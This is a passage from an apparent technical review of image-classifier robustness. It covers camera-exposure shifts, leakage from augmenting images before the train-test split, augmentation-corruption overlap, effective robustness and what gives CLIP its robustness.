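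The manual settings in the test set ranged from ISO 250 to 16,000, with shutter speeds from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second and apertures from f/5 to f/16. The brightest combination is about 17 stops above the darkest, so a 25% brightness change is far too small to imitate many of the photographs.

Baek and colleagues then trained a pretrained ResNet-50 further on a small set of ImageNet pictures, altering them in different ways. In some runs, they replaced half of the pictures with their own photographs of the same pictures, leaving out any that were too distorted to identify. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

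| Training images | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Crops and flips, half camera photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these together | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Compared with crops and flips, DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the computed corruptions in ImageNet-C, but did not improve it on the real changes in camera settings in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and 0.8 points on ImageNet-C. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the camera photographs reduced the gain on ImageNet-ES.

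Training on camera photographs would probably help less with other cameras, screens or rooms. The training and test photographs showed different pictures at different settings, but they came from the same camera, screen and room. The failure of the digital methods may also be specific to this short round of further training. In a separate test by Baek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 originally trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual settings, against 50.2% for a plain ResNet-50. They list a larger pretraining dataset for the augmented network, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

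The plain ResNet-50 scored only 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure, well below its average over the manual settings, even though many of those settings produced nearly black or nearly white pictures. Baek and colleagues conclude that cameras' automatic settings are designed for people rather than models. The set-up may exaggerate the problem, because a camera that measures the light in a dark room tends to over-expose a bright screen.

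### How newer models cope

Larger models and datasets have reduced the problem but not removed it. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) compared networks from early designs to foundation models on several sets of computer-generated corruptions in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. They found that robustness doesn't necessarily increase with the size of the model or its training set, and that the gains from very large models were small for the computing they required.

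One of the tests they used, ImageNet-3DCC, takes the geometry of the scene into account, so it can imitate a near or far focus and movement towards the camera. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to add weather and changes of style to ImageNet-like pictures at gradually increasing strength. When more than 40 classifiers were tested, their ranking changed with both the type of change and its strength. An average over all corruptions can therefore hide that one model fails in light snow and another only in heavy snow. Some of the generated pictures no longer showed the right object, and the filter used to remove them caught 88%.

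Differences between models show more clearly under real camera changes. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs taken under six lighting conditions. The pictured objects reflect light instead of glowing on a screen. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the original pictures and on the photographs with automatic exposure. OpenCLIP-h is an open version of CLIP with 632 million parameters, and DINOv2-g has 1.1 billion.

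| Model | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.2 | 36.2 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 |

Even the best of these lost about a third of its accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse. All four date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The screen seems to have made automatic exposure look worse than it is. Averaged over all the models in the study, accuracy was lower with automatic exposure than with a random manual setting on ImageNet-ES (59.8% against 65.6%) but higher on ImageNet-ES Diverse (34.2% against 21.4%). A single well-chosen manual setting still beat automatic exposure on both datasets, although Baek, Han and colleagues chose that setting using the test photographs.

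Their remedy changes the camera settings and leaves the model unchanged. The camera photographs the same scene at up to 27 settings, and the system keeps the photograph for which the model's prediction has the highest confidence. With this method, DINOv2-g scored 82.9% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, and the plain ResNet-50 scored 43.3%. Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.4 seconds. Taking only a selection with fast shutter speeds requires about 0.16 seconds but loses some accuracy.

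Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, compared real and digital exposure changes more directly. The CLIP model they tested scored 87.6% on the original pictures, 49.0% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The best existing method for adjusting a model or its answers to each test image, often by combining answers from several altered copies, reached 58.2% on ImageNet-ES. Adding copies with different brightness, hue and saturation made the results slightly or clearly worse, depending on the method. Combining answers from several real photographs taken at different settings raised accuracy to 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

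Im and colleagues conclude that software can't recover what the sensor failed to record. That is true of clipped highlights, but it may not explain most of the errors, since people in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's experiment recognised objects in over-exposed photographs that models got wrong. The test also altered pictures only when the model was in use, so it doesn't show the effect of changing brightness during training. Taking several photographs works only when the scene holds still, so it suits a camera fixed above a shop shelf better than one on a moving vehicle.

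## How a test can overstate the benefit of augmentation

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on corruptions generated by software but not on photographs taken under real camera settings, so the measured benefit of augmentation depends partly on the test. Some tests exaggerate the benefit, most simply when the images are altered before some of them are set aside for testing.

### Altered copies in training and test sets

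Suppose a developer stores four altered copies of each photograph along with the original, pools everything, and puts a random 80% of the images into the training set and 20% into the test set. Each test image has four siblings from the same photograph, and each sibling has an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that none of them does is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so about 99.8% of the test images have at least one sibling in training. For k siblings and a training share of p, the probability is

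1 − (1 − p)^k

A network that has memorised a photograph will usually recognise a slightly tilted copy of it. If it is right on 90% of new photographs and on every copy of a photograph it trained on, it will score 99.98% on a test made up almost entirely of such copies. This flow of information from test images into training is called leakage. It also distorts the comparison with a model trained without augmentation, because that model's test contains no altered copies of its training images.

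Ameen, Badary and colleagues measured the effect in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* (2023). They flipped and rotated 11,759 microscope photographs of bladder tissue, showing either cancer or inflammation, to make eight versions of each. On altered test images, the best accuracy was 99.38% when they augmented before setting aside the test images and 97.15% when they augmented afterwards, so the wrong order hid more than three-quarters of the errors. Augmenting only the training images still beat no augmentation, so the benefit was real but smaller than the faulty test suggested. Even 97.15% may be too high. The photographs came from only 90 slides, and the team describes dividing up the photographs, not the slides, so photographs from one slide may have been used for both training and testing.

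Augmenting images before the split can inflate test scores by very different amounts. Gerz (2025), in *Towards Reliable Data Augmentation in Machine Learning*, reports that it raised detection scores by up to 66 percentage points in two case studies, on tomato diseases and rice pests. The inflation was much smaller in a breast cancer study by Zeng and Zhang, described by Ameen and colleagues, that tested a model on both a leaky test set and 30 separate patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, only fell from 85.3% on the leaky set to 84.6% on the separate patients. F1 fell from 86.4% to 77.1%, but F1 depends on how common the positive class is, and cancer was more common in the leaky set because Zeng and Zhang had copied only images with cancer.

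Guides such as *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) and *RIDGE*, a checklist for studies that outline structures in medical images, have warned for years against augmenting a dataset before splitting it. But the mistake persists. *MobileDenseAttn* (2025) describes a brain tumour classifier whose developers used flips, small rotations and brightness changes to enlarge their collection to 6,020 images, and then split it 80-10-10.

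Some public datasets already include augmented copies. LC25000, a set of 25,000 microscope images of lung and colon tissue, contains about twenty versions of each of 1,250 originals. *Convolution Neural Networks for diagnosing colon and lung cancer histopathological images* (2020) describes a random split of all 25,000 images into training and test sets, and *ABCDEFGH* (2025) describes an 80/20 split of the lung images. Because each original has about twenty versions, a random split puts at least one other version of practically every test image in the training set.

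### Searching for the copies

The usual check for copied images compares perceptual hashes, which are short codes, often 64 bits long, that are similar for similar pictures. Two images whose codes differ in only a few bits are probably copies. Mirroring or rotating a picture can change many of the bits, so the check can miss copies altered this way.

Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, checked a public collection of 7,200 brain scans whose curator had announced that the training and test sets no longer overlapped. They computed the code of every image in all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring, and confirmed each match by comparing small versions of both images. Of the 1,600 test images, 1,269 (79%) had a copy in the training set. Many of the others came from patients who also appeared in training, and only 87 test images had no detected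 link to the training set.

The first version of their study, revised before publication, used a search for duplicates that did not check for mirrored or rotated copies. When they kept all copies and all known scans of each patient in the same set, either training or test, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. A search over quarter turns could still miss a copy rotated by 10 degrees, so it is safer to record the original of each copy when making it.

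You can't tell how much duplicates between the training and test sets raise the score from their number alone. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a mouth-disease detector, found near-duplicates in the training set for 259 of 1,500 test images. Of those 259, 135 matched only after mirroring or a half turn. The detector scored 77.1 on the full test set and 77.2 without the 259 images.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of 328,000 labelled photographs of data-centre hardware, provides a cleaner check because its developers trained a model both with and without near-duplicates of the test images. Their split keeps near-duplicates together, so its leakage rate, the share of test images with a near-duplicate in training, is 0. A random split would have a rate of 75%. Putting near-duplicates of test images back into training raised the rate to 37%. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against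 human labels for the test images, but by 3.0 points against labels from a model. A model had also labelled the training images, and a network that memorises a near-duplicate repeats its label even when that label is wrong.

### Corruptions that resemble the training alterations

A test can contain only new photographs and still favour certain kinds of augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur and brightness out of AugMix because ImageNet-C contains them. In 2021, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that leaving out identical operations isn't enough. They trained networks on overlaid copies of an image that they had shifted, sheared or rotated. These networks never trained on blur, but they handled motion blur much better than a network trained on clean images because the overlaid copies look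 blurred. Networks trained on colour changes gained nothing on motion blur.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration t by its average effect on the features that a trained network extracts from an image:

f(t) = average over images x of [ features of t(x) − features of x ]

They then draw a large sample of alterations from the augmentation recipe and find the one closest to the average corruption:

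distance = smallest value of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖ over the sampled alterations a

Here c stands for the versions of one corruption, and the double bars mean the ordinary length of the difference. Suppose there are only two features, and a corruption has the average effect (3, 4). Of four sampled alterations, three have the effect (0, 0) and the fourth has the effect (3, 4). Their average effect is (0.75, 1), which is 3.75 away from the corruption's, but the formula gives a distance of 0.

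The similarity between an augmentation and a test corruption can be measured using the augmented image closest to the corruption, because a network needs few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until the noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of nine alterations on the small CIFAR-10 images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations at a smaller distance from the corruption tended to have lower error on it, with a rank correlation above 0.6; brightness was one of the three exceptions.

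If resemblance produces much of the gain, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, they made 30 new corruptions, such as sparkles, checkerboards and ripples, and picked ten that were far from those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with standard augmentation. These are the errors of ResNet-50, where Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image:

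| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, beating standard augmentation by 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage shrinks to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data, and these did not get consistently worse, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder. The experiment shows that gains on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. It doesn't measure how large the gains would be in use, since few cameras produce checkerboards.

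Mintun and colleagues recommend holding some types of corruption out of development, just as developers hold out some images. Another check is to train a second model without the alterations that overlap with the test. Efe and Temizel (2026) did this in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, for a model that inspects products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. In their test, each image is either unchanged, darkened by 20 to 60%, or shrunk by 5 to 15% within its frame. The full training recipe included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges, and the second model trained without either.

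The scores are AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher fault score than a good one, so guessing gives 50%. CSAD and SALAD are two of the strongest existing methods:

| Model | Original test images | Mixture with altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without the overlapping alterations | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |

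Both of their models lost less than a point, so the overlap doesn't explain the robustness. It made the model slightly better on all images. The comparison with CSAD and SALAD tells us less about augmentation, because Efe and Temizel ran the released versions without retraining them on darkened or shrunken images. All the alterations in the test are also generated by software, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

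Similarly, if the developer of the shop-shelf recipe tests the model on frames darkened by up to 25%, the range used in training, a good score shows little about how it will perform on real photographs from dim aisles.

### Averages that hide changes

Augmentation can leave accuracy nearly unchanged and still change many individual answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, recommend recording a model's answers to the original and the altered version of every image side by side. Each pair then falls into one of five groups. The counts here are invented:

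| Group | Original image | Altered image | Images out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | 700 |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 100 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 90 |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong answer | 60 |
| Changed error | wrong | different wrong answer | 50 |

Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79% because corrections offset most of the harmful flips, but the model gives a different answer for 240 images, or 24%. The drop of 10 images could easily be chance. If each of the 190 flips between right and wrong were equally likely to go either way, the numbers of harmful flips and corrections would typically differ by about √190, or 14. The same table can be used to compare two training recipes on the same test images.

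Confidence can change too. Many systems accept an answer only if the model gives it a high enough probability, and pass the other images to a person. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same category, two possible answers and a threshold of 0.8. The model gives the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 on the originals, and 0.6 and 0.2 on the altered versions. The image that started at 0.9 may have fallen to 0.6, in which case the system merely stopped accepting a correct answer, or to 0.2, in which case it now accepts a wrong answer with a probability of 0.8. You can't tell which happened from two separate lists of results, even with the counts of all five groups.

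Recording results for each image also helps a developer decide which real photographs to take. Wei and colleagues applied 18 computed corruptions to the original pictures that Baek's team had re-photographed from a screen and from prints for ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images it originally got right by the average probability it gave the right answer on the corrupted versions. Under mild camera conditions, the lowest-ranked 20% contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% on prints. When images were ranked by confidence on the original picture instead, the lowest 20% contained 58% and 36%. A random 20% would contain about 20%.

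Giving each image the score of another image in the same category removed most of the ranking's predictive power, so the gain comes from information about the particular image. Under the most extreme conditions for prints, the ranking was hardly better than chance. Computed corruptions can therefore help a developer choose what to photograph, but they can't replace the photographs.

An average over strengths of a change can also hide a model's weakness. Suppose two models score as follows in snow of increasing depth:

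| Model | Lightest | Light | Medium | Heavy | Heaviest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 75% | 50% | 20% | 60.6% |
| B | 70% | 66% | 61% | 56% | 50% | 60.6% |

Two models can have the same average score across all strengths of snow even though one is better in light snow and the other in heavy snow. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of real classifiers can change with strength. They propose recording each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the model gets it wrong. The spread of failure points shows whether a model's accuracy falls steadily or drops sharply at a certain strength.

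### The order of steps in a sound test

1. Record where each photograph came from and group related ones. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) describes groups based on the uploader, the source page, bursts of shots and near-duplicates. For shop shelves, the natural group is the shop.

2. Assign whole groups to training, validation (images for choosing settings) or testing.

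3. Augment only the training images. The developers of *MLHNet-Lung*, a classifier for lung scans, split their originals first and then made 3,900 altered copies from the 1,300 training originals.

4. Search for copies between the sets, including mirrored and rotated ones.

5. Choose the augmentation ranges on the validation images. Repeated choices based on test scores can tune a model to the test, the suspicion that led Recht and colleagues to build ImageNet-V2.

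6. Train one model with the recipe and one without it, and compare their answers image by image. If the test includes computed corruptions, also train a model without the alterations that resemble them.

7. Run the finished models once on untouched images from the place of use.

Ameen and colleagues also recommend augmenting the test set after setting it aside, partly because more test images narrow the margin of error. Rotated copies are reasonable test images for tissue because it has no upright position. But eight versions of one photograph contain much less information than eight different photographs, so counting them as separate images makes the result look more certain than it is.

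Removing duplicates and splitting images before augmenting them can't replace testing on a collection from elsewhere. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) studied a collection of photographs of the back of the eye. One earlier team augmented these images before splitting them into training and test sets and reported 96.1% accuracy. Another split them first and reported 86.1%, though the two teams used different selections of images. Sourav and colleagues removed 942 images that appeared under more than one diagnosis, deleted the remaining exact duplicates, split the rest and augmented only the training set. Their combined model scored 91.3%. With the same decision threshold, it correctly classified 93% of the eyes without glaucoma in their own test set but only 41% in a collection from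 elsewhere.

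## Does augmentation help on new cameras, places and collections?

An augmentation recipe can raise accuracy on photographs from a new source either by making the model better at recognising objects in general, which helps on every collection, or by reducing the extra errors that the new source causes. Both help a developer, but only the second counts as protection against distribution shift. Some of the disagreement about augmentation comes from studies that don't separate the two effects.

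### Measuring the extra errors

Ordinary ImageNet models lie close to the line that Recht and colleagues found, on which accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is about 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points. Suppose two new models score as follows:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, predicted | ImageNet-V2, actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 64.2% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| B | 84% | 73.0% | 72.0% | −1.0 |

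Model B has the higher out-of-distribution accuracy, so it is the better choice for such photographs. Model A does better on them than expected from its ImageNet score, so something in its training may have made it more robust to the shift.

The last column is effective robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as

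effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original test)

where β is the accuracy on the new images that ordinary models with the same original score reach. They fit β on a scale that stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%, so their predictions differ slightly from those of a straight line.

A technique can also raise effective robustness by making the model less accurate. If it lowers a model's accuracy from 76% to 66% on the original test and from 64.2% to 56% on the new one, the line now predicts 53.1% on the new test, so effective robustness is +2.9 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new images with the technique minus accuracy without it. Adversarial training, for example, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, but the ResNet-50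 networks that used it were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the network without it.

### Robustness to corruptions and to new collections

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of the models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as special augmentation or adversarial training, and 30 were trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption. The natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, video frames, and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects on random backgrounds and at random angles.

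Robustness to corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shifts. The correlation between models' effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Effective robustness on a few single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated better with robustness to natural shifts, but models trained with brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on new collections. Handling blur well may be a sign of a generally good model rather than the cause of its robustness.

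Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, the largest gains in effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what standard accuracy predicts) were 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and 1.5 for networks pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. A network trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the gains, because training on a half or even a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left the models on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

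### Paintings and French shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that synthetic techniques don't help with natural shifts. They introduced DeepAugment, which randomly damages a network built to compress or enlarge images, for example by setting some of its weights to zero, and then passes each training picture through it. The output shows the same object with strange colours or textures.

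They tested it on several collections. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurred photographs from Flickr. StreetView StoreFronts asks for the type of business in a picture of a shopfront, and its design separates the causes of a shift. The 200,000 training pictures came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all from a new camera system. Each test set then changed only the camera, the year or the country. These are the error rates of ResNet-50, in per cent:

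| Test images | Plain | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, same 200 categories | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| Shopfronts, same conditions | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 | – |
| Shopfronts, older camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 | – |
| Shopfronts, France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 | – |

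(The plain network gets 36.1% of ImageNet-R right here, against the 25.4% in *Fast and Useful*. Basart and colleagues probably let it choose among the 200 categories only, which makes the test easier.)

Augmentation clearly helped with artistic renditions and real blur. A painting of a dog keeps the dog's shape but not its fur texture, and training on images with scrambled textures makes a network rely less on texture. None of the methods helped much with photos of French shopfronts, where the error rate doubled. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and altering a photo of a Canadian pharmacy doesn't reproduce those differences.

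The older camera raised the plain network's error by only 1.4 points, so augmentation had little added error to remove. The exposure changes in ImageNet-ES hurt accuracy far more, which suggests that "a new camera" is too broad a category to be useful for prediction.

### Where the two studies disagree

Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment with AugMix on ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points, close to the 10.7-point fall in error that Basart and colleagues report. The two figures are similar because the augmentation left accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged.

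The choice of measure matters more for clothing. Basart and colleagues trained networks to name garments in 48,000 photographs, then tested them on pictures in which the garments were smaller, more hidden, or seen from another side. AugMix improved clothing recognition overall but did not make the networks better at handling these changes. It raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.3 on the changed pictures and from 77.6 to 80.4 on familiar ones, so the gap between the two grew slightly.

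The remaining disagreement is over which shifts to count. Taori and colleagues base their main correlation on ImageNet-V2, where Engstrom and colleagues estimate that most of the fall in accuracy comes from harder images. Augmenting with blur or altered textures would not prepare a network for those. But Taori and colleagues report similar conclusions for their other natural shifts, and Basart and colleagues themselves found that varied augmentation usually gave no substantial help on ImageNet-A. Both sets of results fit the narrower claim that augmentation helps when new images differ in texture, sharpness or similar surface properties, but rarely when they show different things or the same things arranged differently.

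The blur in the recipe could plausibly help the shop-shelf model in a shop where the camera has a cheap lens, but it would do little in a country where the packaging differs from that in the training images.

### Controlled mixtures of shapes and colours

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, looked for rules about when each method works. They described every image by its attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object, and had models predict one of them. They produced three kinds of shift by changing the mix of attributes in training. If shape is the label, for example, colour might predict shape in training but not in testing, one colour might be rare in training, or one colour might be missing from training. In the usual test set, all combinations were equally common. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets.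 Four datasets contained simple images of shapes or toys, and the other two were real-world collections of tissue slides from several hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras.

No method did best in every test. When colour was a spurious cue, the best method was a learned augmentation, in which a separate network is trained on the training images to repaint an image from one group in the style of another. Pretraining on ImageNet was best when some attribute values were rare. When values were missing, pretraining and standard ImageNet augmentation did best on the whole. Pretraining wasn't the best choice on either of the real datasets. On tissue slides, augmentation did best, along with a method that trains the network to discard information about which hospital an image came from. On wildlife photographs, different network designs did best.

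Colour changes show why averages over datasets are not very informative. They were essential on two of the simple-object datasets, where colour was irrelevant to the answer, but harmful on tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps when it imitates how the images vary, and may otherwise waste some of the network's capacity. They also admit that nobody can tell from a dataset alone which method will be best.

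### Animals, satellite images and tissue

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to several shifts at once, as usually happens with a new wildlife camera. They trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Simple augmentation performed best overall, on both synthetic and real data.

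Most of the evidence comes from 165 pairs built by choosing images from five datasets of shapes, toys, faces and clothes. Without pretraining, plain ResNet-18 averaged 62.4%, while four augmentation methods (standard ImageNet augmentation, AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment) averaged 69.8%. With ImageNet pretraining, plain ResNet-18 averaged 81.5% and the augmentation methods averaged 83.7%.

Those training sets had only 49 to 1,600 images each, so a network could easily memorise them. Augmentation also improved ResNet-18 when the training and test mixes were the same, so some of the gain is in general accuracy. Jeon and colleagues' averages don't separate that part from effective robustness.

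The other three pairs use real images from the collection that Koh and colleagues assembled. They are the wildlife-camera and tissue tests, and a third in which models identify the type of building or land use in satellite images from other years and regions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so its animal scores aren't comparable with Koh and colleagues' scores averaged over species. "Augmentation" is the average of the four methods, and ViT is a vision transformer.

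| Training | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 27.1 | 82.8 |
| From scratch: ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 28.6 | 75.9 |
| From scratch: augmentation | 49.8 | 29.7 | 74.2 |
| Pretrained: ResNet-18 | 59.5 | 41.1 | 84.4 |
| Pretrained: ResNet-50 | 66.8 | 49.8 | 86.8 |
| Pretrained: ViT | 69.8 | 51.7 | 91.3 |
| Pretrained: augmentation | 66.3 | 49.2 | 89.4 |

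Without pretraining, augmentation did worse than plain ResNet-18 on two of the three datasets, and it lost 8.7 points on tissue slides. With pretraining, it seems to beat ResNet-18 by 5 to 8 points on all three, which would support the headline claim.

That comparison is probably unfair. Jeon and colleagues give ResNet-18 as the base network for all the methods, but they also report that the augmentation runs on the wildlife images used 11,640 MiB of memory, the same as ResNet-50, while ResNet-18 used 3,274. Augmentation adds almost nothing to a network's memory use, so the runs on real images very likely used ResNet-50. Compared with pretrained ResNet-50, average augmentation lost half a point each on animals and satellite images, and gained 2.6 points on tissue. Pretraining improved the same network by 13.4, 21.2 and 10.9 points, respectively.

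AutoAugment did better than the average of the four methods. It improved on pretrained ResNet-50 by 3.4 points on animals, 0.4 on satellite images and 3.8 on tissue. Choosing the best of the four after seeing the test scores overstates the gains, but those on animals and tissue are large enough to take seriously.

The results on tissue slides also fit the narrower claim about surface properties. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and L2D, which learns to change the style of training images, beat every other method on these slides except further training of large vision-language models. With pretraining, L2D reached 94.9%. On animals and satellite images, where the shift involves backgrounds, places and the mix of categories, it scored 2.7 and 4.1 points below pretrained ResNet-50.

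The studies disagree about whether augmentation helps on small datasets. Wiles and colleagues found that the common augmentation methods did poorly as training sets shrank, while Jeon and colleagues found clear gains on very small ones. The strength of the augmentation might explain the difference, since Cubuk and colleagues found that small datasets gain more from augmentation but need a milder version. Neither of the large comparisons tests that explanation.

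### What gave CLIP its robustness

CLIP, which learned to match web pictures with their captions, changed the argument about training data. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lose about 6. Years of work on robustness techniques had not come close to this improvement. Because CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes one by one.

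To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of the original CLIP.

Fang and colleagues then tested 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures from YFCC, a collection on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it categories by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts. Full CLIP training on the same collection gave 37.9% and 19.9%, so the relation between the two scores was nearly the same. Changing the wording of the text prompts also made little difference to effective robustness. They attribute nearly all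 of CLIP's advantage to the mix of training images. However, these were small models with low accuracy, and the experiments don't identify which property of the mix matters.

One of their tests bears directly on augmentation. Several training methods without labels, such as SimCLR, teach a network to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture, so they depend heavily on augmentation. When such methods used only ImageNet pictures, they gave little or no effective robustness, whichever alterations they used. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, provide the scores for twelve of these methods. The table sets three of them beside a CLIP model that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested without further training:

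| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.8% | 15.2% |
| MoCo | ImageNet | 74.4% | 61.1% | 26.1% |
| DINO | ImageNet | 75.1% | 61.4% | 19.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captioned web pictures | 66.7% | 60.9% | 46.1% |

SimCLR and CLIP are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP recognises three times as many sketches. The networks also differ in design, though Fang and colleagues report earlier evidence that design had no effect on CLIP's robustness. MoCo and DINO differ by less than a point on ImageNet but by seven points on sketches, so augmentation, or at least the training method, still makes some difference within a fixed set of pictures.

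In Basart and colleagues' results, a large ResNeXt-101 had an error of 57.5% on ImageNet-R. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered it to 47.9%, while pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures lowered it to 24.2%. Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, which ImageNet's makers had told their workers to reject. Pretraining ResNet-50 on a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million labelled pictures reduced its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Extra data helped much more when it probably included the kind of picture in the test.

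### Does CLIP just recognise its training pictures?

A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have seen the test images, or near copies of them, during training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, an open collection used to reproduce CLIP. It contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no similar image in the collection, and up to 69% of those that had a copy in it.

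That pattern could arise without any memorising, because common objects in clear drawings are both easier and more often copied. To test the effect of overlap directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed it and trained again:

1. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity. They measured similarity by comparing a CLIP model's numerical descriptions of the pictures.
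2. Delete every picture in the web collection that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what remains and run the test.

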